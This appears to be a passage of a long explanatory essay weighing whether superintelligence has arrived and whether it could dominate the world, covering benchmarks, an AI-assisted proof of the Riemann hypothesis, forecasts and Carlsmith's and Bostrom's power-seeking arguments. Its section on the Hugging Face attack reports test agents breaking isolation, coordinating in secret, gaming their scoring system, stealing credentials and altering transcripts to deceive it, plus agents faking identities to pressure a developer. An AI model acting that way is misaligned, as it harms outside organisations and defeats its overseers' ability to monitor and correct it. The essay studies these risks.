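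A system that only equals people in judgement doesn't greatly exceed them in virtually all domains, as Bostrom's definition requires. Smith is using a lower standard, so someone could agree with him about everything AI can do and still deny that superintelligence has arrived.

Wang claims less about the present. According to Mint, he took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that machines are becoming smarter than the best human experts, and compared it to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model got a top score in a mathematics competition for American school students. He relies heavily on mathematics, where the evidence is strongest.

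### Benchmarks

The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

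The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. Errors in the answer key can cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, so part of the rise may come from the corrections, but they can't explain most of it. OpenAI funded the original benchmark and had access to many of the problems. Even so, the result is remarkable, because the problems come from many branches of mathematics and probably no living mathematician could solve nearly all of them.

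ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar video games by trying things, without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra got two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each situation, records what has happened and passes on its moves. The 62.7% came from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's working memory. The foundation regards 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The 99.9% is arguably more relevant to Musk's claim, because a company that sells an AI system can sell the harness with it.

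But even a perfect score couldn't confirm his claim. People can solve all the games, so a system that also solves them has matched people on this test but not necessarily surpassed them. The foundation said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, let alone a superintelligence.

### METR's time horizon

Benchmarks of short problems are weak evidence of how well a model handles long projects, so METR's time horizon is a useful addition. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to find the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts.

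*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports METR's estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns that it can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. So we can't tell from this measure whether progress sped up or slowed in the second half of 2026.

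Sixteen hours is two working days, and a 50% success rate is not good enough for most jobs. METR also reports the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, which is much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on an older set of tasks, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

The gap matters most when one task depends on another. A model that succeeds half the time completes three tasks in a row about 13% of the time (0.5³). At 80% reliability, it completes three in a row about half the time, but ten in a row only about 11% of the time.

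The 80% horizon has been growing too, doubling about every 4.2 months according to the UK's AI Security Institute. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes about 3.4 doublings, so at that rate a later model's 80% horizon would match an earlier model's 50% horizon after about 14 months. The 99% horizon would take longer to reach that length, and there are too few tasks to measure it well.

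Reliability also matters less when a program can check each step, because a model that usually fails can try again until it succeeds. Mathematics has such programs, which helps explain what happened in November.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25% of the numbers up to 100 but only about 7.8% of those up to a million, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this thinning to the complex numbers at which the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all of these, apart from the negative even integers, have a real part of 1/2.

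If he was right, a standard formula for counting primes is extremely accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Three months earlier, a research version of Claude had tried and failed, although Anthropic reported that the model had found a new result about a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

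*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from a four-page note that Alpöge published. In the note, Alpöge traces the work from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November, less than six weeks later. He had the idea to combine two techniques that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting for them in the real one. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". One of Claude's suggestions, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians, was to chain together √X operations called theta lifts for a sum of length X, which means a million operations for a sum of length one trillion.

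#### Is the proof correct?

Early reports disagreed. On the day of the announcement, The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. Independent verification came about a day later.

Alpöge had released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. Such a proof can still go wrong in a few ways. The code might not compile, it might prove a slightly different statement, or the checking program might have a bug. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed each of these possibilities:

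- Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, which experts had vetted.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. A bug in one of them is unlikely to be in the others.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed that the code stated the real problem, but the joint statement contradicts this.

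Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also checked the proof himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He checked both Riemann's original hypothesis and the more general result that Alpöge had announced.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version about 220 times shorter, at roughly 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all accepted it. An error could remain only if several independent programs had failed in the same way, so it's reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved.

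Anthropic has said less about the proof than its employee has. Its web page on the Riemann hypothesis describes only the August result, and Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* cites a Bloomberg report that the company declined to comment on the November result.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, had not decided by December whether to pay. Its president told the BBC that the institute wrote its rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains, so a long wait wouldn't mean anyone had found a mistake.

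#### Does anybody understand it?

Nobody fully understood the proof in the weeks after the announcement, including Alpöge. He admitted in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Some reports, including Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated his statement that the work ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said the number was a joke.

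Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps instead of proving them in ordinary mathematical language.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His former student Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of his own, written without AI, on the same day. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagreed with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In his view, it used to be impossible to have a proof that its author didn't understand, but now it's possible, and work on RH can begin.

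#### What the proof says about superintelligence

The proof is very strong evidence that AI can exceed the best humans in part of mathematics. Number theorists had been trying to find one for 167 years, and Claude supplied steps that an expert couldn't follow. OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and in October it published more than 700 mathematical results at once.

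But Claude didn't choose the approach. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", and Persiflage doesn't know how much of the achievement came from Alpöge's skill and how much from his access to better models and more computing power. Nobody has published a test of the same model working on the problem without Alpöge, so we don't know whether Claude alone can do research at this level.

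Andrew Gordon Wilson, who studies machine learning at New York University, objects that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a theory. A conjecture gives the machine a fixed target, and Lean can check whether the machine has proved it. Riemann had no such target when he connected prime numbers with the zeros of a function on the complex numbers, and no program could have checked whether the connection was worth making.

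The distinction may be less clear in this case. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing types. If Claude's chains of theta lifts turn out to be useful elsewhere, the proof will contain a piece of new theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* judged that it was too early to say, because the proof was so long and rough. If the proof does contain new theory, Wilson's objection will be somewhat weaker, although Claude will still have been working towards a goal that a person set.

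The same article raises the broader possibility that mathematical ability won't carry over to much besides mathematics and programming, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about superintelligence, also describes a limit in a reaction that Mowshowitz reproduces. He expects the methods to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test". He compares the proof to uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade, so on his account something dangerous may be near but hasn't arrived.

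Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bomb, thinks many physicists would consider the bomb a "homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. He may be right about the physics, but the Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of whom built and ran the factories that produced uranium and plutonium. A machine that could solve the physics would still have needed those factories. Wang accepts that know-how and experiments are still missing, but he expects AI to supply them once it can automate AI research.

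### Can AI do AI research?

AI research is a good test of Wang's expectation because a program can check some of the work, such as whether code runs, but not all of it. Deciding whether an experiment answers an interesting question takes judgement.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers for the NeurIPS conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers read the agents' work and rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

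Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a machine's work on their own research question harshly. Both models were also out of date by November. The study is still useful because it separates two abilities that are easy to confuse. An agent may be able to carry out every step of a research project without being able to produce research that experts accept.

The laboratories' own figures for how much of their work AI does have risen quickly. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

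The share that AI leads is not a measure of how much faster research goes. Suppose that 26% of the work now takes no human time at all, and that the rest takes as long as before. The same staff could then do

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as much work as before. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Even the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported wouldn't necessarily make new models arrive sooner.

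OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), found no clear improvement in how OpenAI's models had done on real research tasks from inside the company. AI companies have the best view of what their systems can do, but they also have reasons to present them as advanced, so it is some evidence of the systems' limits that the companies' own documents describe an assistant.

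### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and her colleagues at Google, whose grid separates narrow systems from general ones, define its levels of performance by comparison with people:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least as good as half of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
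| Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Level zero, below these, covers things like calculators, which involve no AI. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its level is the one it reaches on most of these tasks, so weaker results on some don't disqualify it, and a brilliant result in one field doesn't raise its level.

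By late 2026 the best systems had moved up in both columns. They were at least virtuosos at proving theorems, and on the Riemann hypothesis Claude and Alpöge together did what nobody had done before. The best systems were probably competent as general systems, since they could match an ordinary skilled adult on most tasks that take a few hours and had learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions. Rating them "Expert" would be hard to defend, because they were still unreliable on long projects and couldn't yet satisfy the researchers whose questions they took on.

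This placement is a judgement, because benchmarks cover only some of what skilled adults do. Someone who gives more weight to programming and mathematics might say "expert". But Musk's claim requires the superhuman level, three steps above competent, and putting present systems there would mean ignoring a great deal of ordinary work. Smith's superintelligence is easier to place, as a competent general system with superhuman speed and memory. That is impressive and perhaps dangerous, but far from the bottom right-hand corner of the table.

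### Current forecasts

Most forecasters who give a date are predicting AGI rather than superintelligence, and they define AGI differently. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The second milestone is harder to reach partly because it requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might not be able to do.

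In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive, defined as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

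Some people inside the industry expect much faster progress. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would build its successor without human involvement, as The Decoder reported. Others expect the present approach to stop yielding progress. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027.

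All these forecasts predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which most forecasters did not expect so soon. In July, the Metaculus forecast for a solution was in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement it was 2035. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The institute that surveys them had already concluded from benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

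The miss was in mathematics, where AI was already strongest. It is weaker evidence for moving up the dates for the occupations in the institute's definition, many of which have nothing like Lean to check the work. Within about a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether hard search problems have fast general solutions. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the jump is an overreaction.

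## Could a superintelligence dominate the world, and does the argument need the large numbers?

A superintelligence might do only what people ask of it, so the domination claim, that it would gain control over humanity's future, needs its own argument. The usual one has four premises:

1. Machines come to exceed people at skills that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
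2. Some of these machines pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so these machines try to do both.
4. People don't notice in time, or they notice but can't stop the machines.

These premises require the machines to be better than people at certain things, but not by any particular amount.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six steps and estimated how likely each was by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

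| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build machines that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power over people would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such machines | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
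| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The domination claim needs only the first five steps, since the sixth is about how bad domination would be. Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. When he tried lower and higher values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

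Suppose someone in 2026 considers the first two steps certain but accepts Carlsmith's original figures for the rest. The total is then

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

So even someone certain that people will build such machines could think domination unlikely, because most of Carlsmith's uncertainty is about what the machines would do and whether they would succeed.

The machines in the first step of Carlsmith's argument only have to outperform people at "some set of tasks", so they don't have to be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. He also doesn't assume an intelligence explosion or a single machine that takes over. He notes that chimpanzees are powerless in the world even though no individual human rules it, and people could likewise lose power to many competing machines.

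Some people give much higher probabilities. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control in the next few decades "way above 50%" if companies race without restraint to build billions of superintelligent robots. He didn't say how many times smarter than people the robots would have to be.

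### How much smarter would be enough?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than we are, but their fate depends more on us than on themselves because we have cleverer brains. If machines became cleverer than people, our fate might depend on them in the same way.

People didn't have to surpass other animals at everything to dominate them. In the Noahpinion essay that declares superintelligence already here, Noah Smith mentions that his rabbit can distinguish sounds much better than he can. A machine could similarly be worse than people at some mental tasks and still take control.

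Carlsmith finds the comparison with animals suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can decide how to build and train machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess instead. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they point out that we can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish without being as good at chess as it is, but we can easily predict that it will beat us. In their view, as a machine gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

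The chess example also shows how little the size of an advantage can matter. If a top engine is a hundred-to-one favourite against the best human player, it can expect about 99% of the points. At a million to one, it could expect 99.9999%. Its odds would be ten thousand times better, but its expected score would rise by less than one percentage point.

However, chess gives both sides the same pieces. If Stockfish started with only its king and pawns, a decent amateur would beat it. A machine trying to take over the world might start at a similar disadvantage, since people own the data centres, factories and weapons. The advantage in intelligence it would need depends on what it already controls and who opposes it. A machine that already ran most factories might need only a small advantage, while one confined to a single computer might fail however intelligent it was.

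Smith bets that AI could already defeat humanity if it had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an automated supply chain for producing more AI. He concedes that he might be wrong about today's systems, but doubts he will still be wrong in three or four years. If he is right, machines could take over without becoming even twice as smart, let alone a thousand times, and people could prevent it by withholding any one of the three conditions.

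A 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues that intelligence can't be measured objectively, because it is a subjective judgement like beauty or virtue. This objection and Kevin Kelly's similar one are a problem for claims that a machine could be many times more intelligent than a person, but not for the domination argument, which requires only that machines be better than people at particular skills.

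The essay is more convincing when it says that passing the bar exam doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer, since a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Similarly, a machine could outscore every general on a strategy test and still be unable to win a war.

### Would a machine want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun have argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. They say people want power and status because of how our species evolved, and an intelligent machine need not share these desires. Rafizadeh, a political scientist, made a similar objection in Arab News in October 2026 and suggested that a very intelligent machine might discover that cooperation works better than cruelty.

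Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees that we shouldn't expect human desires in a machine. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. But Bostrom thinks a machine could seek power without any desire for it, and he supports this with two theses:

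- The orthogonality thesis states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.
- The instrumental convergence thesis states that certain intermediate goals help to achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It can't calculate anything after somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though it places no value on its own existence. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it also has a reason to acquire them. For similar reasons, it would benefit from better technology and greater intelligence, and from stopping anyone who tried to change its goal.

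Bostrom compares such intermediate goals to filing a tax return. Nobody has a natural drive to file one, but people with very different aims do so to avoid trouble. So even if Pinker and LeCun are right about the wish to dominate, a machine might still try to take control.

Even a machine with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32, because each check would make it slightly more certain. It would do this only if using the resources had no downside for it and it had no better use for them. A machine designed to stop once it was 99.9% certain would not behave this way.

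Bostrom also limits the thesis in ways that people often omit when they repeat it. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily, or one that faces rivals of similar strength. The case for unlimited expansion is clearest for what he calls a "singleton", an agent without serious opposition. Such an agent already dominates the world, so the thesis better explains why a dominant machine would keep expanding than how a machine would come to dominate.

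Rafizadeh's hope that great intelligence leads to kindness conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of that thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. One of his examples is the reward-maximising agent AIXI. Carlsmith gives a simpler example: a program whose goal is to lose at chess. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at losing, but its goal doesn't change to winning.

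Rafizadeh's evidence is that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. But this evidence comes from humans, who evolved to care about others. He warns against projecting the human desire for power onto machines, and the warning applies equally to kindness.

The orthogonality thesis, however, is only about which goals are possible, and companies don't choose goals at random. They train their models to be helpful, so perhaps nearly all superintelligent machines would have goals that people like. But developers can reward or punish only the behaviour they observe, so a system punished for lying might learn either to stop lying or to avoid only the lies they can detect. Carlsmith's 40% for the third step in his table reflects this uncertainty.

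The Persuasion essay also rejects the idea that machines will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. But the domination argument doesn't depend on spontaneous goals, because a machine can do something very different from what people wanted while pursuing a goal they gave it, such as a high score on a test.

### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence that suddenly escapes human control. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their diagram comparing two views of how increases in capability might lead to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, more capable systems are more or less automatically more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think people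 can intervene before greater capability becomes greater power, through institutions, incentives and regulation.

For example, a machine might run a bank better than any banker, but it has no power over the bank until somebody puts it in charge or it breaks in. The bank can limit the first risk by requiring a person's approval for large payments, and the second with better security. Neither precaution requires making the machine less intelligent.

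One reply is that people may give machines power voluntarily. If a bank can serve customers faster and more cheaply by letting AI approve large payments, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. Carlsmith expects this kind of pressure to affect careful companies too, because they would have to compete with careless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to limit the power of AI, but this pressure may lead those same institutions to give AI more power.

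*AI is Not Normal Technology* also criticises their reasoning, arguing that a gradual start wouldn't make AI a normal technology, because its effects need not stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as a statement of a worldview and don't try to answer every objection, but they do reject "fast takeoff", in which AI improves very quickly. If they are wrong about this, institutions will have much less time to adapt.

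Carlsmith partly agrees with them, since he thinks it's far from certain that a machine that seeks power will get it. He lists some of the obstacles:

- Money and equipment: a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, and new technology requires laboratories, workers and experiments.
- Secrecy: large projects are hard to hide, and governments and companies will probably be watching for them.
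- Defences: it isn't enough for a machine to be good at hacking, because it has to defeat the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.

A machine might get around some of these obstacles peacefully. It could earn money by providing useful services, hire people, or persuade them to support it. Copies of a machine might also coordinate better than human organisations do. Carlsmith warns against ruling out strategies that nobody has thought of, but also against assuming that a machine can do anything that physics allows. The limits on what very intelligent machines can plan and predict also apply to their plans for taking over the world.

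Bostrom calls the advantage an agent would need for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that what counts as decisive depends on the agent's situation, because a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to withstand present and future attacks.

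Being far ahead in one technology isn't always enough to dominate the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't rule the world. It had few bombs at first and didn't try to. A machine with unintended goals might be more willing to use its advantage, but it would have the same problem of turning an advantage in one area into control over everything else.

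This is why Carlsmith separates the fourth and fifth steps in his table. Six hurricanes like Katrina would cause about a trillion dollars of damage. Even if machines did that much damage, he thought it more likely than not that they would fail to disempower humanity.

### Would people notice in time?

If AI improves gradually, its developers should see it misbehave before it is strong enough to take over. Carlsmith calls these early failures "warning shots". His examples, from 2021, were AI systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments, gain unauthorised access to resources, or manipulate the signals that reward them.

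He expected people to respond to such failures by recalling products, passing laws or making international agreements. Accidents at nuclear power stations helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans.

Carlsmith still thinks relying on warnings would be too optimistic, for three reasons. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect, so warnings may stop even though the problem remains. And some companies or governments may continue despite the danger. For example, the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896, and scientists began to agree about climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued for decades afterwards.

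Evidence also suggested that organisations would react too slowly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology held in April and June 2025, in which participants had to deal with a loss of control at an AI laboratory. According to the institute, the exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do.

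### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they communicated with one another and got online.

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at the company for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts from 7 to 13 July, including the agents’ written reasoning about what to do.

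*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the reports' findings. About 1,200 agents sent 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them gradually joined the attack, and one agent often coordinated the others' attempts to conceal what they had done.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring system worked, a stranger motive than early reports suggested. They didn't need to look for the answers, because within hours of finding one another they had discovered a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. But they expected the scoring system to detect the shortcut, so they spent most of their effort on getting it to accept their answers as legitimate.

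Difficult problems made this behaviour worse. The test's designers suspected that some problems were impossible. OpenAI reported that its models had concluded the same, and this seems to have led them to cheat. The hardest 22% of the problems made up 93% of those discussed on the message board.

OpenAI didn't learn what its agents had done until a week after the attack. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

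Hugging Face responded faster. According to IST, the company had detected and contained the intrusion before announcing it. The agents had stolen sensitive credentials, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. AI also helped Hugging Face detect the attack and reconstruct what happened. The safety rules of the first models it tried blocked the analysis, so it switched to GLM, a family of Chinese models.

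Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such an incident. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* describes another case, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 reportedly created fake human identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malicious code.

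#### Which premises do the incidents support?

The Hugging Face attack strongly supports the premise about unintended goals. OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve security problems, and the agents tried to get a good score without solving them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

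It gives partial support to instrumental convergence. The agents sought internet access, credentials and information because these would help them with the test, much as Bostrom would predict. But they sought access for a narrow purpose, and the published findings don't describe an attempt to survive indefinitely or to gain power over people. Their task itself also involved breaking into software. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' exact instructions, so it's hard to tell how far they departed from them.

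The evidence is mixed on whether people would notice and stop dangerous machines. OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week, but Hugging Face detected and contained it without knowing where it came from. WeLiveSecurity, a website run by the security company ESET, argues that the attack was slow enough to stop and blames people for failing to control the agents. OpenAI was also running the models with reduced safeguards. Better precautions might have prevented the incident, but the domination argument is partly about whether people will take precautions.

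The Persuasion essay describes it as reassuring that users of leading chatbots can read the text in which the models reason about their instructions. The investigators relied on such text to work out why the agents attacked. But nobody at OpenAI read it in time, and some agents altered transcripts of their own actions to deceive the scoring system, a technique that might also deceive a human investigator.

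The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether machines could take over the world. The agents broke into a technology company, which skilled human hackers also do, and the damage was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. The attack shows that AI systems can cause serious trouble by working together in large numbers, even when none of them is a superintelligence. This is a reason to worry about control before there is a machine a thousand times smarter than people, but it doesn't show that agents of this kind could disempower humanity.

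Still, the attack was a warning shot in Carlsmith's sense. The agents broke out of a contained environment, gained unauthorised access to resources and tried to manipulate their scores, which are three of the four examples he gave five years earlier.

### What if the machines obey?

A superintelligence could also help its owners dominate everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told his followers in September 2026 that AI companies can't control their systems even today. He added that if they succeeded, superintelligences would obey "a tiny handful of people", creating the greatest concentration of power in history.

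The argument is different if people use AI to dominate the world. The machines still have to be better than people at skills that bring power, but they don't need unintended goals. They have to do what their owners want, and the owners have to want control. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out such cases, so the chance that either AI or people using it will dominate the world is higher than his figure for machines alone.

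This argument also needs no particular multiplier. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes that an actor with "sufficiently" more advanced AI could disempower every opponent. How much more advanced the AI must be depends on the opponents. A government with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, and a state could send soldiers to seize a company's data centres. If several companies had equally good systems, none could easily defeat the others, even if every system were far more intelligent than people.

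Obedient machines would, however, remove one traditional limit on power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials willing to carry out orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament, but the special forces they relied on refused, and the coup collapsed. Obedient robots would have followed the order. A machine could be designed to reject such orders, but then its owners would no longer fully control it, and people would have to trust its judgement.

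Measures to stop machines from seizing power can also make it easier for the machines' owners to seize it. For example, a government might allow only a few closely supervised organisations to develop advanced AI, but the people who ran those organisations would then have a great advantage over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about people who use AI for their own ends, and they often favour making powerful AI more widely available. This would prevent a few owners from having a monopoly, but it would also let more people deploy a system they couldn't control.

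## What does talk of superintelligence mean if it is read as a metaphor?

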